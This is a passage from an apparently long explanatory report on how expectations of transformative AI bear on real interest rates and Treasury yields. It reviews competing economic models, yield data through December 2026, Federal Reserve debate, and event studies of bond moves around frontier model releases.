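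Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra percentage point of growth would raise the value of Treasury debt by 108%, while a point less would lower it by 87%, and conclude that Treasuries contain a valuable option on AI. But a bondholder never receives more than the promised dollars. If yields start at 4.5%, even a fall to zero would raise the price of a payment due in six years by only about 30%. The rest of the gain would have to come from a drop in consumer prices that made each dollar worth more, or it would go to someone other than today's bondholders. The calculation is more convincing for small improvements that make full repayment more likely than for an AI boom on the scale of the industrial revolution.

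Congress could also use up the extra revenue. After the surpluses of the late 1990s, it passed large tax cuts in 2001 and 2003, and the surpluses were gone within a couple of years. Kung and colleagues accept that governments feel strong pressure to cut taxes after a windfall and almost none to raise them after a disappointment. How much protection the tax brackets provide is unclear, because the post gives two figures for the rise in revenue from an extra 1% of GDP, 1.07% and 1.53%. Indexing the brackets to wages would remove much of the gain if the figure is 1.53%, but little if it is 1.07%, because most of the gain would then come from slow spending growth.

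The budget might improve less than these rules of thumb imply even if Congress did nothing. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* lists possible reasons: longer lives, support for displaced workers, a shift of income from labour to capital, higher interest costs and an arms race in military AI. According to Bove (2026), the paper estimates that AI could cut deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption could cancel more than half of this. The shift of income matters because the US taxes capital more lightly than labour, according to a Yale Budget Lab report cited by Fortune (2026).

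Still, job losses need not cancel the gain. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examined combinations of faster growth, inequality and job loss. In their harshest scenario, many workers lose their jobs permanently and income shifts almost entirely to the owners of capital. Federal debt reaches only about 126% of GDP in that scenario, according to The Center Square, compared with 175% in the CBO's baseline for 2056.

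Bond prices respond to news that investors do not already have. According to KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank, the CBO's baseline already includes 0.1 percentage points of extra annual growth from AI. If investors trust that forecast, Treasuries should gain only when they come to expect a larger boost. One can also look for the fiscal effect in the price of insurance against a US default. Lustig (2026) reports that the equivalent British price jumped after the unfunded tax cuts of September 2022, but describes US fiscal news as working through a different channel.

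### Saving in case things go badly

Workers in Maresca's model save because they expect to lose out, but people also save when there is only a chance that they will. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will halve their income by year ten and that otherwise it will grow as usual. With γ at 1, this risk raises the price they would pay for a ten-year bond by 10% and lowers the yield they would accept from 2.50% to 1.55%. With γ at 2, it would lower the yield by 2.6 points. The effect requires only that nobody knows who will be displaced and nobody can buy insurance against it. Total income need not fall, since other people may gain what the displaced lose.

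AI could increase both growth and the risk of losing one's job. Werning's benchmark does not cover this case because it holds individual income risks fixed.

How much extra saving lowers interest rates depends on where the savings can go. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes two standard models. In Huggett's model, there is no production and every saver needs a borrower, so the desire to self-insure alone sets the interest rate. In Aiyagari's, savings can also finance firms' capital, so firms can absorb some of the extra savings, and the rate also depends on the return on new capital. An AI building boom increases firms' demand for capital, so Huggett's model probably overstates the fall in rates.

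The bond manager PIMCO thinks precautionary saving may explain why AI news has not pushed rates up. It contrasts AI with the technology boom of the late 1990s, which made workers more productive and raised incomes widely. PIMCO reads current share prices as a sign that a narrower group of capital owners will take most of the gains this time. This account is reasonable, but it infers households' motives from market prices. A rise in saving among people whose jobs are exposed to AI would be direct evidence.

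Uncertainty about the whole economy can have a larger effect, especially on long bonds. Andrews and Farboodi work out the case in which investors are unsure what the long-run growth rate will be. Leaving out extinction and other sources of growth risk, their formula amounts to

yield = ρ + γμ − ½γ²σ²h

where μ is average expected growth, σ is the standard deviation of investors' beliefs about long-run growth and h is the number of years until the bond pays. The last term grows with h because a mistake about the growth rate compounds every year.

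If γ is 2 and AI raises expected growth from 1.5% to 2.5%, the higher growth alone adds two percentage points to every yield. If investors who were certain about growth also become unsure of it by three percentage points either way, that uncertainty lowers the ten-year yield by 1.8 points and the thirty-year yield by 5.4. Together, the two effects would leave the ten-year yield almost unchanged and lower the thirty-year yield by 3.4 points.

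Those numbers depend heavily on the bell curve, because uncertainty about AI lowers yields only if investors see a serious chance that AI will leave them poorer. A curve centred on 2.5% with that spread implies a one-in-five chance that consumption shrinks year after year, and those futures cause most of the fall in the yield. If investors are unsure only whether they will get ordinary growth or a boom, they have no bad outcome to save for. In the earlier example, investors faced this kind of uncertainty, with a 20% chance of a boom, and the bond's yield rose.

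Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Wachter and Wachter in which technology firms' investment implies high but very uncertain growth. But in their own data, Andrews and Farboodi found almost no sign that uncertainty explained how yields moved around model releases. Their test treats the economy as one household, so it cannot rule out a greater fear of individual job loss as an explanation.

The effect on the equity premium depends on which shares people own. Investors will demand a higher return on shares that fall when people lose their jobs. But AI shares might rise at those times, and in the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), investors pay extra for them as a hedge against displacement.

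### Predictions compared

| Model | Key assumption | Safe yields | Equity premium | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues' single household | The people who price bonds share in the boom, or everyone dies | Up | No clear prediction | Long real yields stay flat although bond buyers expect much faster growth |
| Maresca's race for capital | Capital gives its owner a claim on AI labour, and bonds do not | Up steeply | Down, since bonds must pay more than the ordinary return on capital | Households save no more as they come to expect AI sooner |
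| Maresca's excluded workers | Workers lose income and cannot buy risky assets | Slightly down before AI arrives, near zero in the AI economy | Up, from 6% to over 20% | The premium narrows as safe yields fall |
| Caballero's rich savers | Owners save more as their wealth grows | Up during the boom, lower afterwards if it succeeds | No premium for risk; owners earn less than the interest rate during the boom | Short-term real rates fall while AI investment surges |
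| Kung and colleagues' public finances | Tax revenue rises much more than spending, and Congress keeps most of the gain | Down, and more for ordinary Treasuries than for TIPS | Not modelled | Yields fall on AI news without any change in expected inflation, term premiums or convenience yields |
| Precautionary saving | People see a serious chance that AI will make them poorer | Down | Up if shares fall when jobs disappear, lower for shares that act as a hedge | People in exposed jobs do not save more |

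Several of these could operate at once and partly cancel out.

A low or falling yield therefore does not by itself show that investors expect little from AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) drew that conclusion from a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023, which it called "utterly at odds" with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) arriving within 20 years. The thirty-year rate of 1.6% was more relevant, but it supports the conclusion only if expecting such AI would have raised the rate.

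Low yields can still be evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI. As a rough illustration, suppose an observer starts with a 30% belief that investors expect it, and thinks low yields are 90% likely if they do not. The Ramsey rule suggests that expecting it would raise yields. If the observer therefore thinks low yields are only 10% likely when investors expect it, seeing low yields should cut the observer's belief to under 5%. If the observer gives equal weight to the Ramsey rule and to a model in which low yields are 90% likely even if investors expect transformative AI, the belief should fall only to 19%.

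## What the level of real interest rates has shown

A low real rate is stronger evidence about investors' beliefs if long-term real rates have usually been higher when people expected faster growth.

### Expected growth and real rates across countries

Some earlier studies found little connection between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the way those studies measured the real rate. Researchers working with ordinary bonds had to estimate expected inflation, usually by extrapolating from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, US inflation was 3.7% and falling quickly, and professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A researcher who assumed another year of 3.7% would have underestimated the real rate by a percentage point.

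Old bonds also carried a serious risk of default. In the economic historian Paul Schmelzing's long series, real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic wars, probably because lenders feared they would not be repaid.

Chow and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They collected yields on inflation-linked bonds, such as TIPS, from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and ten other countries. For a larger sample of 89 countries, they took ten-year yields on ordinary bonds and subtracted professional forecasters' predictions of inflation over the same period. They also subtracted an allowance for default risk, based on the price of default insurance.

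In the November 2023 version of their paper, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher in the inflation-linked sample, but only 0.2 points higher in the larger one. They trust comparisons of changes more, because these suffer less from errors in measuring the level. When a country's growth forecast rose by a point, its real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by 0.53 on average.

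These results support the Ramsey rule's prediction that real interest rates rise with expected growth, but they are little help in interpreting any one yield. Changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in real-rate changes. The rest came from other causes or from measurement error.

These data also cover much smaller changes in growth than transformative AI might bring. If real rates rise by 0.53 percentage points for each point of expected growth, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise them by about 15 points. But the main results exclude every case in which a growth forecast moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, because the measurements are noisiest in volatile times. The estimate therefore comes from small revisions, and nobody has observed how bond markets respond to a revision of 28 points. Chow and colleagues argue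 that such a huge change should outweigh everything else that moves rates. That is reasonable as long as the effect of each extra point of growth does not fade at high growth rates.

The paper also finds that in the US, UK, Australia and Canada, higher real rates at the end of a year tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Few of the data points are independent, because the periods overlap (the decade after 2005 shares nine years with the decade after 2006). The data contain ten separate decades, three each for the UK and Canada and two each for the US and Australia. For the US and the UK, they contain only one separate twenty-year period each. Even the separate periods are not fully independent, because growth in the four countries tends to rise and fall together.

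Over the same years, populations also aged and retirements lengthened, and both changes could have lowered real rates whatever people expected about growth. The 2023 version of the paper had an unfinished section that was meant to isolate cause and effect by using patent announcements as news about growth. Higher expected growth probably raises real rates, but there is too little historical evidence to estimate by how much in an AI boom.

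### The 2023 reading

In January 2023, when Chow and colleagues published their post, the thirty-year TIPS yield averaged 1.42%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). That was far below the 5.9% they had calculated from Cotra's timeline, so they concluded that either transformative AI was far off or the market was badly mistaken.

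In May 2023, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* called interest rates "historically low" and cited a thirty-year real yield of 1.6%. That was low compared with the start of 2010, when the yield was above 2%, but it was close to the highest since 2011, and the yield had been negative eighteen months earlier.

Nobody can yet judge whether the 2023 reading was right, because it concerned the next thirty to fifty years. But someone who bet against it, expecting AI to raise real rates, would have made money. An inflation-protected bond making a single payment in January 2053 would have lost about a third of its real value by December 2026, though real rates may have risen for reasons other than AI.

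### Real yields from 2020 to December 2026

During the pandemic, real yields fell so low that buyers of thirty-year TIPS accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power. The table shows how far yields have risen since. The monthly averages come from FRED's thirty-year series and its ten-year series, in an edition that runs to 2024, and the daily figures come from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

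| Date | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020, average | 0.04% | 0.43% |
| November 2021, average | −1.06% | −0.44% |
| January 2023, average | 1.29% | 1.42% |
| October 2023, average | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| December 2024, average | 2.09% | 2.31% |
| 4 August 2026 | 2.40% | 2.96% |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91% | 3.28% |

In early August 2026, the thirty-year yield was higher than in any month from the start of the series in 2010 to May 2026. The ten-year yield averaged 2.40% in August, just below its previous monthly high in October 2023. It then averaged 2.64% in September and 2.78% in October, according to FRED's latest figures.

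Only part of the rise in real interest rates since the pandemic looks permanent. Christensen and Rudebusch report that many estimates of the natural rate of interest, r*, have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. Surveys of professional forecasters and Federal Reserve policymakers show an increase, as do models based on bond prices. One statistical model of the economy shows a smaller increase. The thirty-year real yield rose by three percentage points between November 2021 and the end of 2025, so perhaps a third of that rise was a lasting change in the natural rate. Christensen and Rudebusch warn that six years of data is too little to separate a trend from a temporary swing with much confidence.

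Halperin still thought in March 2026 that markets were not expecting transformative AI soon. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. Halperin thought expected growth of 30% would clearly raise the rate, but the effect of 5% would be hard to detect. The yield has since risen by another half point but is still far from what Halperin would expect before 30% growth.

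The new level cannot be reliably converted into a probability of transformative AI, because the estimate of what the rate would be without it is unreliable. The 2023 calculations put the thirty-year rate at 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, and a 10% chance of arrival within twenty years added half a point. The yield of 3.28% in December 2026 matches that total almost exactly. But in November 2021, the actual yield was more than three points below 2.8%, which would imply a negative probability.

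Yields on ordinary Treasuries attracted more attention that autumn. The ten-year yield reached 5.04% on 15 September, its highest since July 2007. A Xinhua report in Global Times, *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026), attributed the rise to oil prices, the war against Iran, government spending, persistent inflation and expected increases in the Federal Reserve's policy rate. Ehsan's *The 10-Year Yield Just Broke Its 2007 Peak* (2026) pointed out that by 1 October the yield had passed its 2007 peak even though inflation was cooling. On 2 December, the ten-year yield was 5.07% and the thirty-year yield was 5.42%, according to the Federal Reserve.

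TIPS yields help show how much of this rise came from fear of inflation. On 4 August, the ten-year Treasury yielded 2.23 percentage points more than the ten-year TIPS, a gap that roughly measures expected inflation. By 2 December, the gap had narrowed to 2.16 points, so the real yield had risen slightly more than the ordinary yield. Inflation may still have mattered indirectly, by leading investors to expect tighter monetary policy.

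### Rival explanations for the rise in 2026

Tighter monetary policy probably explains some of the rise in real yields. The Federal Reserve's policy rate rose from 3.63% in early August to 3.89% in early December. Expected increases in that rate should mainly affect shorter bonds, and five-year TIPS yields did rise the most. They went from 1.47% at the end of 2025, according to ALFRED's five-year series, to 2.72% on 2 December, while the thirty-year yield rose only 0.7 percentage points from its December 2025 average.

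A belief in early transformative AI could produce a similar pattern, because it would raise rates for the years around the expected arrival and have less effect on later ones. Futures on the policy rate would help to distinguish this explanation from monetary tightening. If they imply enough tightening to account for the rise in five-year real yields, AI is not needed to explain that rise. However, the five-year and thirty-year yields together imply that the average real rate for years six to thirty rose by about 0.6 points in 2026, and one round of tightening would not normally affect rates so far ahead.

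Even if AI caused the whole increase, the implied change in beliefs would be moderate. Suppose investors had newly come to fear that a dollar would be worthless after AI arrived. The rise in the five-year yield lowers the price of a payment due in five years by 6%, and the rise in the thirty-year yield lowers that of a payment due in thirty years by 19%. Investors would thus have added six percentage points to the chance of arrival by the end of 2031, and 19 points to the chance by the end of 2056. These increases would have to be somewhat larger if money kept some value after AI arrived, and could also be larger if precautionary saving was holding yields down at the same time.

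Borrowing by hyperscalers is a more direct link between AI and interest rates. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond sale of about $27 billion and thought such borrowing was probably already raising rates. A Reuters columnist suggested that the scale of planned AI spending was perhaps affecting bonds more than the oil shock from the Iran war. If investors are struggling to absorb so many new bonds, hyperscalers' yields should rise relative to those of the Treasury and of other companies with similar credit ratings. Yields should also rise when a hyperscaler announces a large sale, and ease when borrowing slows. A general belief in early transformative AI would raise Treasury and corporate yields together, whether or not anyone was selling new bonds.

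These explanations overlap, since firms base their borrowing for data centres partly on their own forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Heavy borrowing is therefore good evidence of what the managers of AI companies expect, but much weaker evidence about the views of the pension funds and insurers that buy the bonds.

Large government deficits also use up savings that could otherwise go to private borrowers. Christensen and Rudebusch found that fiscal news accounted for only about 20% of the increase in r* so far this decade, and thought even that was probably an overestimate. But their bond data stop at the end of 2025, so the later rise could have a different cause. Comparing countries would help identify the cause, because investors who expect AI to transform the world economy should demand higher real yields everywhere, including in countries with small deficits. If real yields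 rose mainly in countries that borrow heavily, and on days with bad budget news, deficits would be the better explanation. A rise in the price of insurance against a US default would also support that explanation.

Treasury yields can also rise without anyone changing their mind about the future value of money, if the convenience yield (the premium investors pay for Treasuries' safety) shrinks. Interest-rate swaps, contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, offer a good test because their fixed rates do not include this premium. If Treasury yields rose by half a point and swap rates did not move, AI would be an unlikely cause, since people who expect AI to make them rich or kill them should demand higher returns on both.

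TIPS yields have been misleading in a related way before. The ten-year yield averaged 2.89% in November 2008, almost exactly its level on 2 December 2026. The 2008 yield was high largely because TIPS were hard to sell during the financial crisis, and the US did not go on to have a decade of rapid growth.

The remaining explanation is that investors have become more confident about growth. Based on the average estimate from Chow and colleagues, to account for the 0.7-point rise in the thirty-year yield in 2026, investors would have to expect annual growth to be about 1.3 points higher for three decades. The CBO's baseline attributes only 0.1 points of annual growth to AI. If investors had become that much more optimistic, at least some of that optimism should appear in professional forecasters' long-range predictions.

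The prices of options that pay only if long-term interest rates become extremely high would be the most useful for distinguishing a belief in transformative AI from ordinary optimism. An investor who has raised a growth forecast from 2% to 3% has little reason to buy an option that pays when rates pass 10%, but one who sees a one-in-five chance of 30% growth should be eager to buy it. Strong demand for these options would be much better evidence of belief in transformative AI than a thirty-year yield of 3.28%, though fear of runaway inflation could also raise their prices unless they were tied to real rates.

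Several of these forces probably contributed to the rise. Monetary policy seems the most likely main cause for short bonds, and heavy private and public borrowing is a plausible one for long bonds. Neither requires bond buyers to expect transformative AI. But the cause is not settled. Christensen and Rudebusch call the earlier rise in r*, up to 2025, a puzzle, and they also found that AI news did not explain it.

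### The disagreement at the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI raises or lowers r*. Barr expects more investment and less saving to push it up. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh takes nearly the opposite view, which Stephen Miran also argued as a governor. On this view, AI will expand what the economy can produce so much that the Fed can keep real rates low for some time without overheating it. Warsh has described AI as "structurally disinflationary".

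Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates depends on how quickly spending catches up with production. Suppose AI allows the economy to produce 3% more next year. If households and firms spend no more than they otherwise would, some goods will go unsold, inflation will fall and the Fed can cut rates. But if households spend more because they expect higher wages, and firms build data centres before the extra goods arrive, spending could rise by more than 3% and the Fed would need higher rates.

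Even if Miran and Warsh are right about the next few years, they could be wrong about r*, which excludes temporary shocks. A sudden fall in production costs justifies a lower policy rate only until spending adjusts. r* stays lower only if something keeps people saving more or firms investing less. Barr's argument is therefore more convincing, at least for an AI boom that resembles earlier technology booms.

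Precautionary saving and better public finances could also lower r*. This argument is stronger than the Miran-Warsh one because it does not require production to stay ahead of spending. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* suggests that these two forces could outweigh the upward pull of faster growth on r* over the medium term.

The officials also disagree about other influences on r*. Christopher Waller, another governor, warned in 2024 that large deficits would push it up, while Miran argued in 2025 that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing it strongly down. Readers can therefore infer little about an official's opinion of AI from their estimate of r*.

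Recent bond prices do not show whether Warsh or Barr is right. Between August and December 2026, the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields narrowed slightly, which is consistent with Warsh's expectation of lower inflation, but real yields also rose, as Barr's expectation of a higher r* would imply. The Fed was raising its policy rate during those months, which alone could have caused both changes.

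The dispute also affects how bond buyers should respond to good news about AI. A buyer who agrees with Barr should expect higher policy rates and demand a higher yield, while one who expects the Fed to follow Warsh's reasoning should accept a lower yield, even if both expect transformative AI at the same time.

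## How bond yields moved around AI model releases

Many things could explain the rise in real yields since 2021, so we can infer little about investors' views on AI from the level of yields. Researchers have tried to isolate AI's effect by looking only at the days around important model releases, when investors presumably learned something about how fast the technology was progressing.

### How an event study works

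In an event study, the researcher lists dates on which a certain kind of news arrived, ideally choosing them without looking at prices. The researcher then sets a window around each date, measures how much a yield changed over the window, and averages the changes. Every window also contains other news. If that news has no connection with the chosen dates, it should raise yields about as often as it lowers them, and its effects should mostly cancel out in the average.

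Suppose the ten-year yield fell by 12 basis points around one release, rose by 4 around another and fell by 10 around a third, for an average fall of 6. To test whether that is unusual, the researcher picks three dates at random, calculates the average change around them and repeats this thousands of times. If 3% of the random sets show a fall of at least 6 basis points, the researcher doubles that to 6%, because an equally large rise would also have counted as a finding. This gives a p-value of about 0.06, which means that a result this extreme would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the news had no effect. Economists usually want a p-value below 0.05, though many treat anything below 0.10 as weak evidence.

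### Thirty dates, four labs

Andrews and Farboodi have carried out the most thorough study of this kind. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates of flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025. They chose the labs whose models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They preferred releases to earnings announcements because a release is mainly news about what AI can do, and only indirectly about a company's profits.

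They used windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each release, or roughly three and six weeks. Windows this long allow for investors who need time to work out what a model can do, and for people who knew about it early. But the windows overlap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, for example, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. If yields fell on 6 August, a simple average would count the fall twice, once after the Claude release and once before the GPT-5 release.

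Andrews and Farboodi therefore treat each day's change in yield as a sum of contributions, one from every release whose window includes that day. They then use a regression to estimate the typical contribution for each day before or after a release. This works fully only if every release has the same effect, so they call it an imperfect solution.

Yields on both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS fell around the releases. In the simple averages, ordinary Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. A ten-basis-point fall raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years by about 1%, which is a lot for an asset with no direct connection to AI.

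Thirty dates with overlapping windows are much weaker evidence than 30 separate experiments. Each window covers 61 trading days, so together they add up to 1,830 days, more than twice the number of trading days in the whole period.

### Could it be chance?

To see how often chance would produce such falls, Andrews and Farboodi first ran a permutation test. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as in the real list. The test assumes that, within a given year, the labs could just as easily have released their models on any other trading day. That would be wrong if labs respond to each other's releases. OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models between 12 and 18 November 2025, and random dates rarely cluster so closely.

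Their other main test, the time-shift test, keeps the real release dates and their bunching. It shifts the whole history of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction and repeats the calculation at each step. If yields fall much more around the releases without a shift than with one, chance is a less likely explanation. The test assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release it uses, which leaves only 22 of the 30 dates and makes a real effect harder to detect.

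They applied these tests to 12 series of bond yields, so one or two could look significant by chance. To correct for this, they compared the most extreme movement in any series with the most extreme movement in each random or shifted version. The table gives the corrected p-values and also splits the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general artificial intelligence earlier or later.

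| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier forecast | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later forecast | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, the evidence is suggestive at best. Testing two windows gives a researcher two chances to find an effect, and Andrews and Farboodi point out that doubling the smaller p-value corrects for this. The corrected p-value is 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The longer windows give weaker results, probably because they include more unrelated news.

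### Good news without bad news

The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases that moved the forecast earlier. Doubling their smaller p-values gives 0.014 and 0.06. Yields fell around these releases in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but around the other 13, they fell in some years and rose in others.

Over the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when forecasters brought their date forward more, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. The corrected p-value is 0.003, but this probably overstates the evidence because the test treats overlapping releases as separate observations. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days later, so their windows share 28 of 31 trading days, and the changes in yields and forecasts around them must be almost the same. Over the longer window, the p-value is 0.441.

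Yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases, although news of slower progress should raise them if news of faster progress lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases may have been good news in other ways. They looked at a different Metaculus question, on whether AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The average probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases that brought news of faster progress and by 0.5 points around the 13 disappointing ones, which may therefore have been weaker good news rather than bad news.

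The evidence for this is limited. The probability had been above 95% since autumn 2023 and had little room to rise, so nearly all of the difference comes from the earliest releases. The probability rose around three of the 13 disappointing releases, fell around one and stayed flat around the other nine.

The explanation also creates a problem, because investors who keep getting good surprises should learn to expect them. If yields reliably fell around releases, traders could profit by buying bonds a few weeks beforehand, which would remove the pattern. AI progress may have surprised people in the same direction for three years. Or a release may be good news mainly because it could have come later, in which case yields should drift upwards on days without a release. Yields did rise on other days, but there were many other reasons for that.

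### Shares, company bonds and default insurance

Around both groups of releases, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price moved much as they did around random dates, apart from brief exceptions early in the windows. This is a little surprising, since lower yields should by themselves raise share prices. Investors may have become less optimistic about profits or started to demand a higher equity premium. Share prices also vary so much over six or twelve weeks that a study of 30 dates could easily miss a rise of 1% or 2%.

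A broad index can also stay flat while money moves from some companies to others. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the shares most and least sensitive to AI. From the day before a release to the day after, the most sensitive shares outperformed the least sensitive by about 1.1% on average around 29 frontier releases, compared with 0.3% around 36 releases from other developers. Investors evidently react to new models within days, though their reaction is better evidence about which companies will gain than about the future of the whole economy.

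Company bond yields fell around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, much as Treasury yields did. The spread, the extra yield companies pay over the government, narrowed slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Spreads widened around the 13 other releases, and this statistically significant change is one of the few signs that investors noticed those releases. Perhaps slower AI progress makes heavy borrowers in the AI industry look riskier, but Andrews and Farboodi are cautious about interpreting the result.

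The price of five-year insurance against a US default moved around AI releases mostly as it did around random dates. This counts against the idea that AI news lowers Treasury yields by making the government more creditworthy. Five-year insurance is a poor guide to the government's solvency in 2050, but the fiscal explanation also has to account for the fall in five-year Treasury yields. If the government had become safer but companies had not, corporate bond spreads should have widened around the good news, and they did not.

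### What the falls would imply about beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi also calculated how much investors' beliefs would have to change to produce the falls in yields. They used the yields on TIPS of different maturities to work out real rates for the period from 10 to 20 years ahead. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points more around the average release than around other dates.

Under the Ramsey rule, if impatience does not change, a fall of 0.098 percentage points in yields implies that investors expect lower growth or see a lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or an economy so rich that money has no use. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome enters the rule directly, so it would have to fall by 0.098 points to explain the whole change. Growth is multiplied by γ, which is set at 2, so expected annual growth would have to fall by half as much, or 0.049 points.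 A mixture of the two would also work, but greater uncertainty about growth explains almost none of the fall.

Over 30 releases, these small numbers add up to a loss of 1.47 points of yearly growth, or a fall of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi concede that such changes may seem surprisingly large, and that the model behind them is implausible in important ways. It treats the economy as one household that can insure against every risk, and it assumes particular mathematical forms for preferences and uncertainty.

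Actual yields also cast doubt on a 2.93-point fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. That chance would have had to start at 2.93% or higher, but the entire thirty-year real yield averaged only 1.42% in January 2023, and that yield had to cover impatience and ordinary growth too. The totals are also too high because the calculation adds up simple averages over overlapping 61-day windows, which counts many days more than once. The figures per release are more useful than the totals, but they still depend on the model.

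At maturities of nine years or more, ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, so a lower chance of an extreme outcome cannot fully explain the gains. Human extinction would make an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS of the same maturity equally worthless. If only the chance of extinction had changed, their prices would have moved by the same percentage. The difference is only marginally significant at nine years but clearer for longer bonds, and it suggests that investors also expected lower inflation in the long run.

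The estimates have shrunk as the sample has grown. The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 and estimated that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.208 points per release. The current estimate is less than half that. The list of labs and the methods also changed, but early estimates from small samples are often too large.

Taken literally, the calculation also implies that investors became more pessimistic about growth, or less worried about extinction, just as forecasters came to expect AI sooner. The models in which AI raises growth while lowering safe yields avoid this odd implication, but the data are not enough to tell which of these models is right. Andrews and Farboodi conclude, more modestly, that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, though even this conclusion requires that AI news caused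 the falls in yields.

### Open-weight models

Nearly all the models in these samples were closed, meaning the developer does not release the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases between November 2022 and August 2025, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

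The thirty-year Treasury yield fell by 17.6 basis points relative to its trend from 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 days after, but rose by 12.8 basis points around open-weight releases. TIPS yields moved in the same directions, but only about half as much. When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

This does not fit well with the view that AI progress in general lowers yields, since open and closed models use much the same technology. Investors may think that open models will spread the gains from AI more widely, which would give workers less reason to save as a precaution, or that they will lead more companies to borrow and invest, which would add to the demand for capital. Either change would push yields up.

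The rise in yields around open-weight releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. It was often hard to distinguish from the general trend when the analysis used five-day windows or controlled for other economic news. Björkegren also tested the method on random dates and found that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 92% of the time, so the reported p-values are somewhat too low.

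Many open and closed releases also came close together. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, so the regression estimates opposite effects from two 31-day windows that share 29 days. However, the contrast between open and closed releases also appears in simple medians, which do not depend on the regression, and no single release accounts for it.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yield movements between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, the distinction that mattered most for Andrews and Farboodi. Mixing open and closed models could have hidden a difference. Among closed models alone, yields seemed to fall more when the forecast moved earlier, but Björkegren describes those estimates as extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 dates from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell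 around the releases that moved the forecast earlier, though with less statistical significance.

The disagreement leaves two ways to divide the same few years of data, and each produces a striking pattern. The evidence that yields fell is strongest for closed releases that brought the forecast forward. It is much less clear whether yields fell because of faster progress, the type of licence or something else those releases had in common.

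### Three-day windows

Christensen and Rudebusch used three-day windows, from the day before each release to the day after, for 26 dates up to September 2025. They object to long windows because other economic news can distort the results unpredictably. Investors have a financial incentive to work out quickly what news means, so a short window should catch most of their reaction.

Christensen and Rudebusch were mainly interested in r*, the natural rate of interest. They estimated it with four models that use bond prices to infer the real short-term rate investors expect five to ten years ahead. The models remove the term premium, and some also remove the compensation investors want for holding bonds that are hard to sell. The researchers then added up only the daily changes inside the AI windows.

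Across all the AI windows combined, the four estimates of r* fell by 23 to 35 basis points. Three of these falls were statistically significant, two of them only at the looser 10% level. Over all days, the estimates rose by 96 to 147 points from their lows in 2020 and 2021. AI releases therefore cannot explain the rise in r*, unless investors absorbed the news at other times, for example through company earnings calls or as they saw more people using AI.

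The ten-year TIPS yield fell by 1.29 basis points a day during the same windows, or about 97 basis points over 75 days. The average fall in r* was 28 basis points. Most of the fall in real yields must therefore have come from lower premiums or lower expected rates over the next few years, rather than from a lower natural rate. PIMCO, using one of the same four models, attributed about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases to the term premium.

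Other counts with short windows also show falls:

- Kung and colleagues found that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days around 17 releases, and by 9.0 points over fifteen days.
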